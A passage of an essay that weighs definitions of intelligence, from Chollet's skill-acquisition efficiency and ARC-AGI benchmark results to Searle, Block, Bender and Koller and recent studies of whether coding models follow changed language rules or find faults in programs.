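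Chollet, an AI researcher and software engineer, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill is a poor sign of intelligence, because a developer can buy almost any amount of it with enough training data or built-in knowledge. What matters is skill-acquisition efficiency, or how much new skill a system gains for a given amount of prior knowledge and experience. Leaving out the weights in his full formula, the idea is roughly

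$$\text{intelligence} \approx \text{average over tasks of } \frac{\text{skill} \times \text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{prior knowledge} + \text{experience}}$$

Generalisation difficulty is how far a task differs from what the system has already met.

Suppose one programmer has studied ten million examples and builds 95 of every 100 requested apps correctly, while another has studied a hundred examples and builds 90 correctly. A company that needs those apps should hire the first. But if both began with the same knowledge, Chollet would consider the second far more intelligent, because she reached nearly the same skill with a hundred-thousandth of the experience. If the company switches to a new programming language, she may be useful again after another hundred examples, while her colleague may need millions more. Chollet's judgment could change if she had already spent twenty years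 programming in other languages, because that would count as prior knowledge.

A language model looks like the first programmer. It has read more code than anyone could in a lifetime, including many apps like the habit tracker, so producing another one counts for little under Chollet's formula. The comparison with people is inexact, because people also get prior knowledge from evolution and childhood, and nobody knows how to measure that in the same units as terabytes of code.

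Chollet's practical solution was a set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, that need only what nearly everyone learns early in life, such as that objects persist and that shapes can be symmetrical. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a hidden rule has changed them, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2024), Chollet said that GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3, one of the first models trained to reason at length before answering, scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times the computation.

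A harder set, ARC-AGI-2, followed in March 2025. Its puzzles take people about 300 seconds on average, compared with 30 seconds for those in ARC-AGI-1. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded to run these tests, now lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 in its *Results*.

These scores may overstate how much the models learn from the examples they are given. A developer can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the correct ones, millions of times. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the Foundation reports a sign that models had seen such puzzles before. The puzzles represent colours as numbers. The prompt given to Gemini 3 Deep Think did not mention the benchmark's name or the colour code, but the model's written reasoning correctly identified 3 as green and 6 as magenta.

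*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes networks with just seven million parameters and no pre-training that also achieved competitive results on such puzzles. Such a network could not write a habit tracker, but by Chollet's definition it could still be more intelligent than a language model within the narrow scope of these puzzles, because it started with so little.

### What ARC-AGI-3 asks of a player

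ARC-AGI-3, which the Foundation released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, they can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. They get no explanation of what the keys do, what the shapes are or how to win. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. The easy first level serves as a tutorial, and later levels combine rules that the player has had to discover.

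The score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with people who were also playing for the first time. If the reference player completes a level in $h$ actions and the model in $a$, the model scores $(h/a)^2$ for that level, with a cap on the bonus for beating the reference player. A model that takes 100 actions where the reference player took 10 earns 1% for that level. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the first level makes up one fifteenth of the score and the last makes up five fifteenths.

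The Foundation says humans can solve 100% of the games. It had ten members of the public try each game and kept only those that at least two finished. Some people can therefore finish each game, but a typical person might not finish them all.

At release, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest among models, at 0.50%. ARC Prize (2026) gave the frontier score as 0.26% in its launch announcement. For comparison, a player who completed only the tutorial level of every five-level game, using three times as many actions as the reference player, would score $\tfrac{1}{9} \times \tfrac{1}{15}$, or 0.74%.

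In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only whatever notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses context management designed by the model's maker, which for Astra preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compresses the history when it grows long.

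### What the scores show about learning

The 0.50% score shows that the March models could not work out unfamiliar games under these conditions, but their difficulty was not simply in seeing the grid or choosing a move. A harness built at Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game. On another game, the model scored 0.0% with or without the harness. Researchers had built such harnesses by working from a few of the public games, and the Foundation concluded that the harnesses mostly supplied strategies devised by people. It therefore excludes harnesses built for the benchmark from its official results.

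Poor memory explains some of the low scores. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that preserving the model's reasoning and compressing long histories tripled the score of GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. Neither setting gives the model any information about the games. With both settings on, Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had passed the first level in the official harness.

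Astra's 62.7% is the figure to compare with March's 0.50%, because the software in March also carried a model's previous reply forward to the next move. Small differences in the set-up can't explain so large a rise. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises a widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%, because Sol's score came from the Standard harness. The like-for-like comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%, still an eightfold gain.

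The 99.9% is better evidence of how well the whole system can learn, because people also keep their train of thought between moves. In this harness, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer actions per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer actions than machines even after machines could finish the games, and acknowledges that this did not happen. Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in this harness, well above its best result in the Standard harness. Much of the gap between 62.7% and 99.9% therefore seems to come from the model retaining what it has learned, rather than thinking more about each move.

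Later models have matched this result. By 17 November 2026, ARC Prize listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. Its table doesn't separate ARC-AGI-3 scores by harness, so these may not be comparable with the 62.7%. Still, the benchmark is no longer useful for comparing the leading models with each other, although it is for comparing them with many other models. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scores 94.5% on ARC-AGI-1, only four points below GPT-6.2, but 5.81% on ARC-AGI-3.

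None of these scores measures everything in Chollet's formula, because they count actions in the game but not the computation between actions or the training beforehand. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 each, while the human testers received about $13 per game attempted and $5 per game completed. The Foundation tries to make prior knowledge irrelevant by designing games unlike existing ones and keeping most of them private. But it warns that a developer could train a model on large numbers of imitations of these games, and ARC Prize does not report how much practice Astra had with games of this kind.

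OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at Astra's launch that people might look back on Astra as the model that marked the arrival of artificial general intelligence (Live Science, *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*). ARC Prize does not make that claim. Unlike most of the world, its games are small, have fixed goals, and always respond the same way to the same action.

In another run, Astra used a third harness, called PRO-LONG, which let it write and run code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a program to find routes, added the rules for combat, wrote another program to model moving patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened on the screen. ARC Prize treats this as the joint performance of the model and its tools, since the human testers had no computer to program. But this general-purpose use of programming would count toward intelligence under Legg and Hutter's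 definition.

These results weaken an argument against the models that was easier to maintain when the best score was 0.50%. In the paper that introduced the benchmark, the Foundation wrote that models reason well only where they have plenty of relevant knowledge and exact feedback on whether an answer is right. Programming has both. It attributed the models' success there to training for particular tasks, and contrasted this with the way people reason in unfamiliar territory.

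The results are weaker evidence about vague requests. A game without instructions resembles a vague request because the player has to discover the goal, but the game shows when a player has completed a level. A model building a habit tracker gets no such signal when it guesses the right rule for streaks. A closer test of Chollet's idea would use a programming language invented for the test. Researchers could give a model and some experienced programmers the same short manual and twenty examples, ask both for small apps, and count how many failed attempts each needs before the apps suit the people who asked for them.

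### The argument in Nature that models already have human-level intelligence

In February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in *Nature* that current language models have human-level general intelligence. They reason that we recognise general intelligence in people from what they do, and that models now do as wide a range of things, and do them as well, as individual people we call intelligent. In their view, intelligence does not require anything the models still lack.

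They begin by informally defining a generally intelligent system as one that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. Johnson explains that they require both breadth (ability in many fields) and depth (strong performance within them). They don't require perfection, mastery of every field, a human way of working or superhuman ability, because no individual person has all of these. This seems a fair answer to critics who cite one absurd mistake as proof that a model isn't intelligent.

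Other critics object to how Chen and his co-authors use the definition. In the comments on Daily Nous, Daniel Story notes that they define general intelligence by what humans can do, but then say that counting tasks that need a body shows a bias towards humans. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that the definition is less demanding than the original meaning of "artificial general intelligence", which was robust and flexible competence in unfamiliar conditions, and cite Legg and Hutter as an example. Chen and his co-authors are free to use a weaker definition, but readers who know the older one will take their conclusion to mean more than they have argued for.

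They sort their evidence into three tiers. The lowest is basic literacy and ordinary conversation, roughly what Turing's game tests. The next includes gold-medal results at academic olympiads, doctoral-level problems in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery. They say models have reached the first two tiers, and that the highest can't be a requirement because very few people reach it.

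Quattrociocchi and colleagues reply that developers often train models on the benchmarks themselves or on similar material, so high scores may not carry over to other conditions. They also describe a study in which people and models rated the reliability of news sources. The two often gave the same final ratings, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to withhold judgment while the models gave confident answers. Programming models do something similar when they implement one interpretation of a vague request without asking about the others. The reply's claim that models struggle with long tasks and with novelty was easier to defend before September's results on ARC-AGI-3.

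The most disputed premise is that behaviour is enough to show intelligence. Chen and his co-authors point out that we don't look inside other people's heads before calling them intelligent, and they see no reason to treat machines differently. Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, replies on Daily Nous that we already know other people have brains like ours, and that this knowledge supports inferring intelligence from their behaviour. He compares it to shopping for fruit. A quick look is normally enough to tell that an apple grew on a tree, but it would not be enough if many people had spent years making convincing imitations. He adds that a large enough table of stored answers could in principle produce the right behaviour without intelligence.

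Maudlin's comparison is a good reason to ask for more evidence from a machine than from a person, but it doesn't show how much more. He says that no output, however good, would be enough unless we also knew how the system produced it. If he is right, every definition in this section fails, since none requires anything beyond behaviour and the resources that went into it.

Alfredo Vannacci makes a different objection to the same premise. In *AI and the human mind* (2026), he argues that the known mechanism by which models generate text is enough to explain their behaviour, so there is no need to infer intelligence as well. On this view, only behaviour that the mechanism couldn't fully explain would establish intelligence. This standard is too strict, because human intelligence presumably has a mechanism too.

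Chen and his co-authors also answer objections about what models lack. To the objection that models don't set their own goals, they reply that the Oracle of Delphi would count as intelligent if it answered every question correctly, even though it only spoke when asked. They accept that coding agents normally act only when a user gives them a task. To the objection that models have no bodies, they reply that people would consider an alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's disability did not diminish his intelligence. Will Conner, another commenter, thinks these replies dismiss the objections too quickly. He suggests that general intelligence may require transferring knowledge between fields, forming new goals in new situations and adapting to feedback, all of which Hawking did.

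Critics say that children learn from far fewer examples than models do. Chen and his co-authors answer that a chess master who took ten years to reach mastery plays as well as one who took a single year. That is true, but Chollet would say that the second player is more intelligent, and most people would expect her to learn another game faster too. This reply shows most clearly that the argument assumes intelligence is performance, an assumption these critics reject.

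If intelligence is defined by performance, the argument that these models are intelligent is strong, and newer models have made it stronger. But it still relies on exams designed for people. An olympiad medal is good evidence of wider ability in a person because human abilities tend to be correlated, and a model's abilities may not be correlated in the same way.

### Whether "intelligence" is too vague to use

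Some writers conclude that the dispute is mostly about a word. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post about the *Nature* article, argues that the main problem is the question rather than the answer, and criticises a slip from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence". Pinker says that no logician has ever set out what general intelligence would consist of. The philosopher Cameron Buckner notes on Daily Nous that most of the major AI textbooks quickly replace "intelligence" with something more definite, such as rational decision-making.

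Easwaran accepts that people are more general in their intelligence than thermostats or bacteria. But he argues that some animals and some artificial systems have strengths so different from ours that neither they nor we count as "more general", just as neither of two partly overlapping circles contains the other. He suspects that talk of general intelligence seems precise because of Turing's work on computation. Turing proved that one machine of the kind he described can carry out any computation that any other can, but there is no corresponding proof that one intelligence could do whatever any other can.

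Chen and his co-authors accept that general intelligence has no sharp boundary, but they don't think this matters much. Humans clearly have it and pocket calculators clearly don't, and people easily use many words with blurred edges, such as "tall" or "alive".

"Intelligent" is a vague word, like "tall", but its definitions also measure different things, whereas people who disagree about whether someone is tall are all measuring height. People who use different definitions of intelligence can therefore disagree even when they know all the facts. After ten million examples, the first of the two imaginary programmers is better at the job and worse at learning, and observing her further won't show whether intelligence is skill at the job or the ability to learn.

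The word "intelligence" is still useful, but anyone who says that a model is or isn't intelligent should say which definition they mean. Better tests would also help. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, a guest on Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), argues that researchers lack adequate methods for measuring cognition in machines and could adapt the ones psychologists use with babies and animals. Those methods exist partly because behaviour is easy to misread. In the early 1900s, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic was responding to small movements by the people around it.

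Applied to a model that turns vague requests into working programs, the definitions give these verdicts:

| Definition | Verdict on program writing | What the verdict depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Turing's imitation game | Probably a pass, if the model has instructions to slow down and ask questions | How carefully the judge questions it |
| Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence | Almost no credit for the programs alone | The language used to measure complexity, and how far programming helps in other environments |
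| Yudkowsky's efficient cross-domain optimization | Powerful optimisation | Which alternatives and resources one counts, and how the model does in other domains |
| Chollet's skill-acquisition efficiency | Little credit for familiar apps, more for requests without close precedents | How much the model already knew, and how many attempts it needs |
| Breadth and depth (Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks) | Good evidence of depth in one field | Whether behaviour is enough, and how the model does in other fields |

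## Whether intelligence also requires comprehension

A critic could accept every verdict in that table and still object that the model doesn't comprehend the programs it writes. A system comprehends a program if it grasps what the program does and why. For a habit tracker, that would include understanding that a missed day resets the streak and that streaks are meant to encourage the user to keep up the habit.

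Critics claim that the right output isn't enough for intelligence, because a system could produce it without comprehension. Ned Block argued for this by looking at how a system finds its answers, John Searle by asking what running a program can achieve, and Emily Bender and Alexander Koller by asking what anything can learn from text alone.

### Block's lookup-table machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that could pass an hour-long Turing test. People can type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour, so a team could, given enough time, list all the ones in which the second speaker's lines make sense. When the interrogator types a line, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with it and prints the next line. When the interrogator replies, the machine finds a conversation that begins with all three lines,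 and it continues this way until the hour is over. Block thought such a machine would be about as intelligent as a toaster, because the people who compiled the list did all the thinking.

A similar machine for programming would have a table that paired every possible request with an app a good programmer had written for it. It would deliver an excellent habit tracker by looking up the request in the table.

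Block used the machine to defend what he called psychologism, the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it. On this view, two systems could behave identically in every possible situation and still differ in intelligence. The argument works only if the machine could match an intelligent person's behaviour and would still not be intelligent.

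Critics of the first premise say that nobody could build the machine because the list would be far too long. Block answers that the machine only has to be logically possible. He was attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and a definition of intelligence is wrong if it includes a machine that isn't intelligent, even an imaginary one. That seems right for definitions, but his argument is much weaker against the claim that behaviour is good evidence of intelligence, since evidence only has to be reliable in the actual world.

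*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply to Block, agrees that the machine lacks intelligence but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour rather than its processes. If that is right, the machine never behaved quite like a person. Suppose someone asks it whether yesterday's update to a software library broke anything. Its list contains sensible conversations in which the update did and sensible ones in which it didn't, but nothing in the machine connects either kind to the actual update, whereas a person could go and look. Rejecting the second premise outright requires saying that a very long list is intelligent, which few people find attractive.

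### How large the table would have to be

The objection about length is easy to check for language models. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of possible requests of 20 tokens is

$$50{,}000^{20} \approx 9.5 \times 10^{93}$$

or about $10^{94}$. A model with a trillion parameters, each stored as a 16-bit number, holds $1.6 \times 10^{13}$ bits. That leaves about $6 \times 10^{80}$ requests for every bit, which is more than the usual estimate of the number of atoms in the observable universe.

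Most of those requests are gibberish, so the full count overstates how many the table would need to cover. Suppose only five tokens would sensibly continue a request at each point. That leaves $5^{20}$, or about $9.5 \times 10^{13}$, sensible 20-token requests, which is still six for every bit in the model. The table would also have to store the answers, and an uncompressed answer of 1,000 tokens takes about 15,600 bits. A language model is therefore not Block's machine, and the forum essay *against llm reductionism* is right to reject "look-up table" as a description of one.

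By the same arithmetic, a model could memorise fragments of code and recombine them to answer requests that nobody had ever typed. A trillion parameters could in principle hold a billion programs of 1,000 tokens each. A million fragments of 20 tokens would take up only about 0.002% of that space, and a program made of 50 such fragments could take any of $10^{300}$ forms.

Whether recombining fragments would count as comprehension depends on how the model chose them. In an app that tracks streaks, the fragment that saves a date has to match the one that reads it, and both have to suit the rule for streaks. If the model chose fragments because they usually occur together, it would do well on common apps and badly on unusual ones. To reliably choose fragments that work together for a new purpose, it would have to keep track of what each one does. Recombining fragments would then no longer be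 an alternative to comprehension, and the phrase would also describe most human programming.

Some earlier results suggest that models rely on memory. For example, Claude Sonnet 4's HumanEval score dropped when Akli and colleagues renamed the functions. To test whether models do more than remember, researchers need problems in which the usual combination is wrong.

### Searle's Chinese room

The philosopher John Searle asked in *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980) whether running the right program could ever amount to understanding. He imagined a man who reads only English, alone in a room with a set of rulebooks. People outside push cards with Chinese writing under the door. The man looks up the shapes on each card in the books and copies the reply they specify onto another card. The rules are so good that the people outside think they are corresponding with a fluent writer, but the man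 has no idea what any card is about.

Now suppose one card asks for a habit tracker, and he copies out several pages of code. Somebody types the code in and it runs, but he doesn't know it is an app.

The argument has three premises:

1. A person could carry out by hand any program that a computer runs.
2. The man would give fluent replies without grasping what they mean.
3. If carrying out the program doesn't give the man that grasp, it doesn't give it to a computer either.

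The man in the Chinese room could in principle carry out a language model's computation by hand, but critics such as the philosopher Daniel Dennett complain that the story hides the scale of the task. A model that used a trillion parameters for every token would need about two trillion additions and multiplications per token. At one operation a second, the man would need about 63,000 years for each token. The sense that nothing in the room could comprehend anything comes from picturing a man with a few books, and may not be reliable for a process of that size.

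The second premise is hard to deny for the man on his first day. After years of copying, he might notice which characters tend to appear in replies to which others, and begin to guess at their meaning. Searle would say that this learning is separate from following the rules, which the man could do perfectly without it.

Most of the dispute is about the third premise. One reply to Searle is that the man is only one part of the room, much as a processor is one part of a laptop, and the whole could have an ability that he lacks. Searle answered that the man could memorise the books and work outdoors. He would then contain the whole system, and Chinese would still mean nothing to him. But people can't necessarily report everything that goes on inside them. If the man had memorised the rules of a chess program without knowing that they were about chess, he could beat strong players, and something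 in his head would be keeping track of the pieces. This shows that Searle assumed his third premise rather than proved it, though it doesn't show that the room comprehends Chinese.

Searle believed that brains produce understanding through their particular biology, and that a computer simulation of understanding isn't understanding, just as a simulated storm isn't wet. The comparison fits programming awkwardly, because if the man in Searle's Chinese room copies out a habit tracker, it is a real habit tracker. The dispute is over whether simulated comprehension is likewise real comprehension, or only a simulation, like the storm.

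Because Searle grants the room perfect behaviour from the start, no test of a model's programs could refute him or support him.

### Form without meaning

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the computational linguists Bender and Koller argue that a system trained only on form has no way to learn meaning. They define form as the observable part of language, such as marks on a page. They define meaning as a relation $M \subseteq E \times I$ between expressions, $E$, and the intentions people use them to communicate, $I$, which usually concern something outside language. Understanding an expression, in their account, is recovering the intention behind it. Their argument makes a claim about learning that experiments can address.

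They illustrated this with a thought experiment about an octopus. Two people stranded on separate islands write to each other through an undersea cable. The octopus taps the cable, learns which messages tend to follow which, and eventually starts answering in place of one of them. It manages the small talk, but then the other person writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus can't help, because it has never connected the word "stick" with an actual stick. They also imagined a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub, with no compiler and no sample inputs or outputs. They thought it absurd to expect such a model to work out what a program would do when run.

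Their first premise is that meaning connects language with something outside it. Philosophers who think a word's meaning lies largely in its use, or in what follows from it, would say that text already contains much of the meaning. This view is more persuasive for a word like "therefore" than for one like "stick". Code falls in between, because an instruction gets its meaning partly from the rest of the program and partly from what a machine does with it.

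The next premise, that models see only form, was true of many language models in 2020 but isn't true of the ones that now write programs. Reinforcement learning runs their code and rewards the results, and a harness shows them error messages and finished pages. Even ordinary public code contains tests that pair an instruction with its expected result. Bender and Koller restricted their conclusion to systems trained on form alone, so it doesn't cover what these models could learn about how programs behave. The conclusion applies better to what they could learn about users, because training runs code millions of times but rarely involves an actual user, such as someone upset about losing a forty-day streak.

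The last premise is that no amount of form reveals the relation to meaning. The obvious objection is that text contains information about its subject. People wrote the programs on GitHub to do things, so a system that worked out what those programs do would be better at predicting their text.

The phrase "stochastic parrots" comes from a 2021 paper by Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues. It describes a system that joins pieces of language it has seen according to how often they occur together, not what they mean. Such a system would write a program by choosing fragments of code because they usually occur together.

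### The objection that models only predict the next word

People often make the point more briefly by saying that a model only predicts the next word. The blogger Scott Alexander replies in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026) that this confuses the process that shaped a system with how it works. Evolution shaped the human brain by selecting for survival and reproduction, but someone doing a sum isn't thinking about either. He adds that, according to one leading theory in neuroscience, the brain itself learns by constantly predicting what it will sense next. Training adjusts a model to predict more accurately, but it doesn't specify which internal calculations the model must use.

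This is a good reply to the claim that models "only" predict, but it doesn't show that they comprehend anything. Training for prediction could also have produced Block's lookup table, if there had been room for one, or a stock of fragments with statistics for joining them. To tell whether models comprehend, we have to find out which calculations training did produce.

### Clever Hans

Psychologists have faced this kind of problem before, with Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic. In *The math-solving horse who fooled scientists still haunts AI research*, Toohey (2026) describes how Wilhelm von Osten, a German mathematics teacher, would ask Hans questions. If asked for the date of the Friday after Tuesday the eighth, for example, Hans would tap his hoof eleven times. In 1904 a commission of 13, including a vet, a circus manager and the director of the Berlin zoo, found no trickery.

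There was none. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst later varied the conditions and found that Hans did well only when he could see somebody who knew the answer. People tensed slightly, without realising it, as the taps approached the right number, and Hans stopped when he reached it because they relaxed.

Pfungst had to separate the arithmetic from the cue that normally came with it, because asking Hans more sums in the usual way would never have revealed that he relied on the cue. In programs, the cues are the usual meanings of symbols and the usual ways of combining code, which are right nearly every time. Researchers have therefore looked inside models for signs that they rely on more than these cues, or changed the rules so that the usual answer is wrong.

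### Traces of program states in a small model

In a study first released in 2023, Charles Jin and Martin Rinard of MIT trained a small language model to predict the next token of randomly generated programs in Karel, a teaching language whose commands steer a robot around a grid. Each program came with examples of the grid before and after it ran, but the text never showed where the robot was in between. They trained a second, simpler network, called a probe, to read those intermediate positions from the numbers inside the model. The probe's accuracy improved over the course of the language model's training, roughly in step with the model's ability to write correct programs.

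A probe could in theory compute the positions from a record of the commands in the model. To check, Jin and Rinard gave the commands new meanings, for example by exchanging left and right, and trained new probes to read the positions that would result. The new probes were less accurate. If the original probes had been computing the positions, the new meanings should have been about as easy to learn as the old ones, so the model probably contained the original positions.

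The experiment counts against the idea that next-token training can produce only statistics about which tokens go together. However, the training data included before-and-after grids, so the model did not learn from form alone. Karel is also a very small language, and the experiment doesn't show how far the same is true of large models and real programming languages. Other researchers have since traced some mechanisms inside large models, and the experiments below test how large models behave.

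### Changing the rules of a language

Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, gave 11 models programs in a stripped-down version of C, with formal rules for what every symbol does, and asked them to work out the final values of the variables without running any code. In one version, the rules swapped the meanings of familiar symbols, so that + meant subtract and < meant greater than. The line `x = 7 + 2` would then set x to 5, and a model that answered 9 would have used the ordinary meaning of +. Another version replaced the symbols with characters from the ancient Caucasian Albanian script, which only the rules explained. Most models could match the rules with plain English descriptions almost perfectly, so the notation was not the main obstacle.

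The table shows the percentage of programs for which each of three stronger models got every final value right. The short programs are adapted from human-written ones and have a median length of 19 lines. A random code generator produced the long ones, which have a median length of 794 lines.

| Model | Short: ordinary rules | Short: exchanged symbols | Short: unfamiliar symbols | Long: ordinary rules | Long: exchanged symbols | Long: unfamiliar symbols |
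|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 97 | 94 | 69 | 26 | 49 |
| GPT-5-mini | 99 | 79 | 94 | 51 | 14 | 23 |
| QwQ 32B | 98 | 71 | 82 | 16 | 0 | 3 |

Exchanging the symbols usually lowered scores more than replacing them with unfamiliar ones, although the models got equally complete rules in both cases. An unfamiliar symbol has no ordinary meaning to interfere with the new one. The difference was largest in a weaker model, DeepSeek's reasoning version of Llama 70B, which scored 88% on the short programs with ordinary rules, 58% with unfamiliar symbols and 2% with exchanged ones. A score of 2% on programs of about 20 lines is strong evidence that the model was not following the rules it was given.

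Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the rules with exchanged symbols on short programs, scoring 97%, so the paper's title is too sweeping even for models from 2025. Its score of 26% on long programs is harder to interpret. The median short program runs for 20 steps and the median long one for 190, so at the same error rate per step Gemini would have scored $0.97^{9.5}$, or about 75%, on the long programs. Their deeply nested conditions and loops made them harder under any rules, and the exchanged symbols added a great deal to the difficulty.

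That is still weak evidence against comprehension. Programmers know what a minus sign is, but many would make a mistake somewhere in 800 lines in which + meant minus. They would also normally let a computer do the work.

Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*, tested whether the models had failed merely because there were so many steps. They kept the same language and rules but set an easier task, which was to say whether a program would run or stop with an error, and which rule it broke. They took 491 valid programs and made five faulty copies of each, for 2,946 programs in all. The faults were dividing by zero, taking a remainder after division by zero, using an undeclared variable, and placing either of two loop-control commands, `break` and `continue`, outside a loop.

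The best model on the short programs, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained to reason, got 99% right with ordinary rules and 77% with exchanged symbols. Most of the test didn't depend on the exchange, which makes this failure look much milder than the earlier ones. A misplaced `break`, for example, is an error whatever + means. Only division by zero looks different under the new rules, because the symbol for multiplication now means divide, and those programs make up a sixth of the total. A model that ignored the new rules could therefore lose as little as 17 points. Marinov and colleagues confirm that accuracy on division by zero fell when they exchanged the symbols. The overall drop of 22 points is about what one would expect from a model that mostly read the symbols in the ordinary way.

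Here, unfamiliar symbols lowered scores more than exchanged ones did, by a median of 32 points against 19. This reverses the earlier order, probably because the models now had to recognise `break` and `continue` without the familiar words. Some errors were clerical. In one five-line program, the DeepSeek model correctly identified a remainder after division by zero but was marked as failing because it cited rule 24 instead of rule 23.

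Newer models may well do better. Marinov and colleagues tested only open-weight models with at most 32 billion parameters, and the strongest model in the earlier study was Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-6 Astra has since worked out the unstated rules of the games in ARC-AGI-3, so the leading models are unlikely to still ignore stated rules in a 20-line program. Their performance on the long programs is harder to predict.

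### Finding faults in nearly correct programs

A programmer who comprehends a program should be able to tell where it will go wrong. *VIBEPASS* (Bansal, Jiao et al., 2026) tested 12 models on this ability, using 173 faulty programs that other models had written for 76 competition problems. Each program passed between 10% and 90% of the official tests. The models had to expose each fault by writing a test that the program fails, consisting of a permitted input and its correct output. For example, if a streak counter goes wrong only at New Year, dates in March are a permitted input but don't expose the fault.

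When Bansal and colleagues told models that a program had a fault, 86.4% of the models' test inputs were valid, but only 61.3% of the tests exposed the fault. When the models first had to decide whether the program was faulty, they got both the decision and the test right 49.9% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, scoring 79.8% on exposing known faults and 75.1% on the combined task.

Across the 12 models, those that solved more of the problems also tended to expose more of the known faults. The correlation is about 0.80, although the weakest models account for much of it. Some models were still much better at writing programs than at finding faults in them. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 92.1% of the problems but noticed and exposed only 48.0% of the faults, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved fewer problems (57.9%) but exposed more faults (69.9%). From differences like these, Bansal and colleagues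 conclude that finding faults doesn't scale with general coding ability, which is a stronger claim than their figures support.

The models fixed 58.6% of the programs when they knew only that a fault existed, and 51.8% when they had to write a test first. A test that missed the fault tended to misdirect the repair. According to the summary on Salesforce's *VIBEPASS* page, even strong reasoning models did worse at repairing a partly correct program than at writing one from scratch. We would expect this if they had learned what solutions to such problems usually look like but were less good at following what a particular program does. But human programmers also complain that other people's code is easier to rewrite than to fix, so we would need to test people on the same task to compare them with the models.

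All 12 models date from March 2026 or earlier, so the averages are probably out of date. The gap between writing programs and finding faults in them may remain, though, because newer models could have improved at both.

A model's ability to explain a solution doesn't settle whether it understands the solution either. *Coding Triangle* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) scored several older models, including DeepSeek-V3, on explaining, coding and testing solutions to 200 competition problems. The explanations scored up to 20 points higher than the code. Giving a model its own explanation as a guide hardly improved its code, whereas giving it a person's explanation helped a lot. Wrong programs by different models also tended to fail the same test cases, while people's wrong programs failed in more varied ways. The models seem to have learned the same habits from similar training data.

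### Naur's theory of a program

Working out the values of variables shows a grasp of what a program does. Comprehension also includes knowing why the program does it, which the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur addressed in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985). He argued that programmers' main product is a theory, meaning their knowledge of how the program relates to the activity it supports. The code and documents record only part of this theory. Someone who has it can explain which part of the world each part of the program deals with, justify how each part is written, and respond well to a request for a change by seeing how the change resembles what the program already does.

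His main example was a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a particular machine. The group that wrote it gave it to a second group, which wanted to extend it to handle a slightly larger language. The second group had the complete code, full documentation and personal advice, but several of its proposals added patches instead of using facilities already in the design. The original programmers saw this at once and found simple solutions within the existing structure. Years later, after other people had extended the compiler without the original programmers' help, the structure was still visible but had lost most of its use.

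A programming agent is often in the position of the second group. It starts a new session with the code and perhaps some notes, but not the reasoning behind them, unless the harness has kept it. Suppose a user asks for the habit tracker to handle habits that repeat three times a week. If the agent understands that a streak measures how long someone has kept to their goal, it will count successful weeks. If it doesn't, it may keep the daily rule and add an exception for four days off, say Tuesday, Thursday and the weekend. Both versions pass a test for someone who runs on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays, but the second resets her streak the first time she moves a run to a Tuesday.

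Requests for changes are therefore a better test of comprehension than requests for new programs. *FlowCheck* (2026) reports a small study in which Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V3 and the commercial service Lovable each built four apps, then added a feature, reorganised the code and modified an existing feature. Checking the results against expectations written beforehand revealed 23 failures. Every app and every system had at least one. That is about one failure for every two stages, worse than one would hope from programmers with Naur's kind of theory, though the total includes the first stage, when there was nothing to modify.

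Naur also thought that the theory behind a program can't be written down in full, so the program effectively dies when the people who built it leave. Agents that repair unfamiliar projects make this look too pessimistic. He could answer that a program can pass its tests and still be undergoing the slow decay he saw in the compiler, which only became obvious over years.

### What behaviour could and could not show

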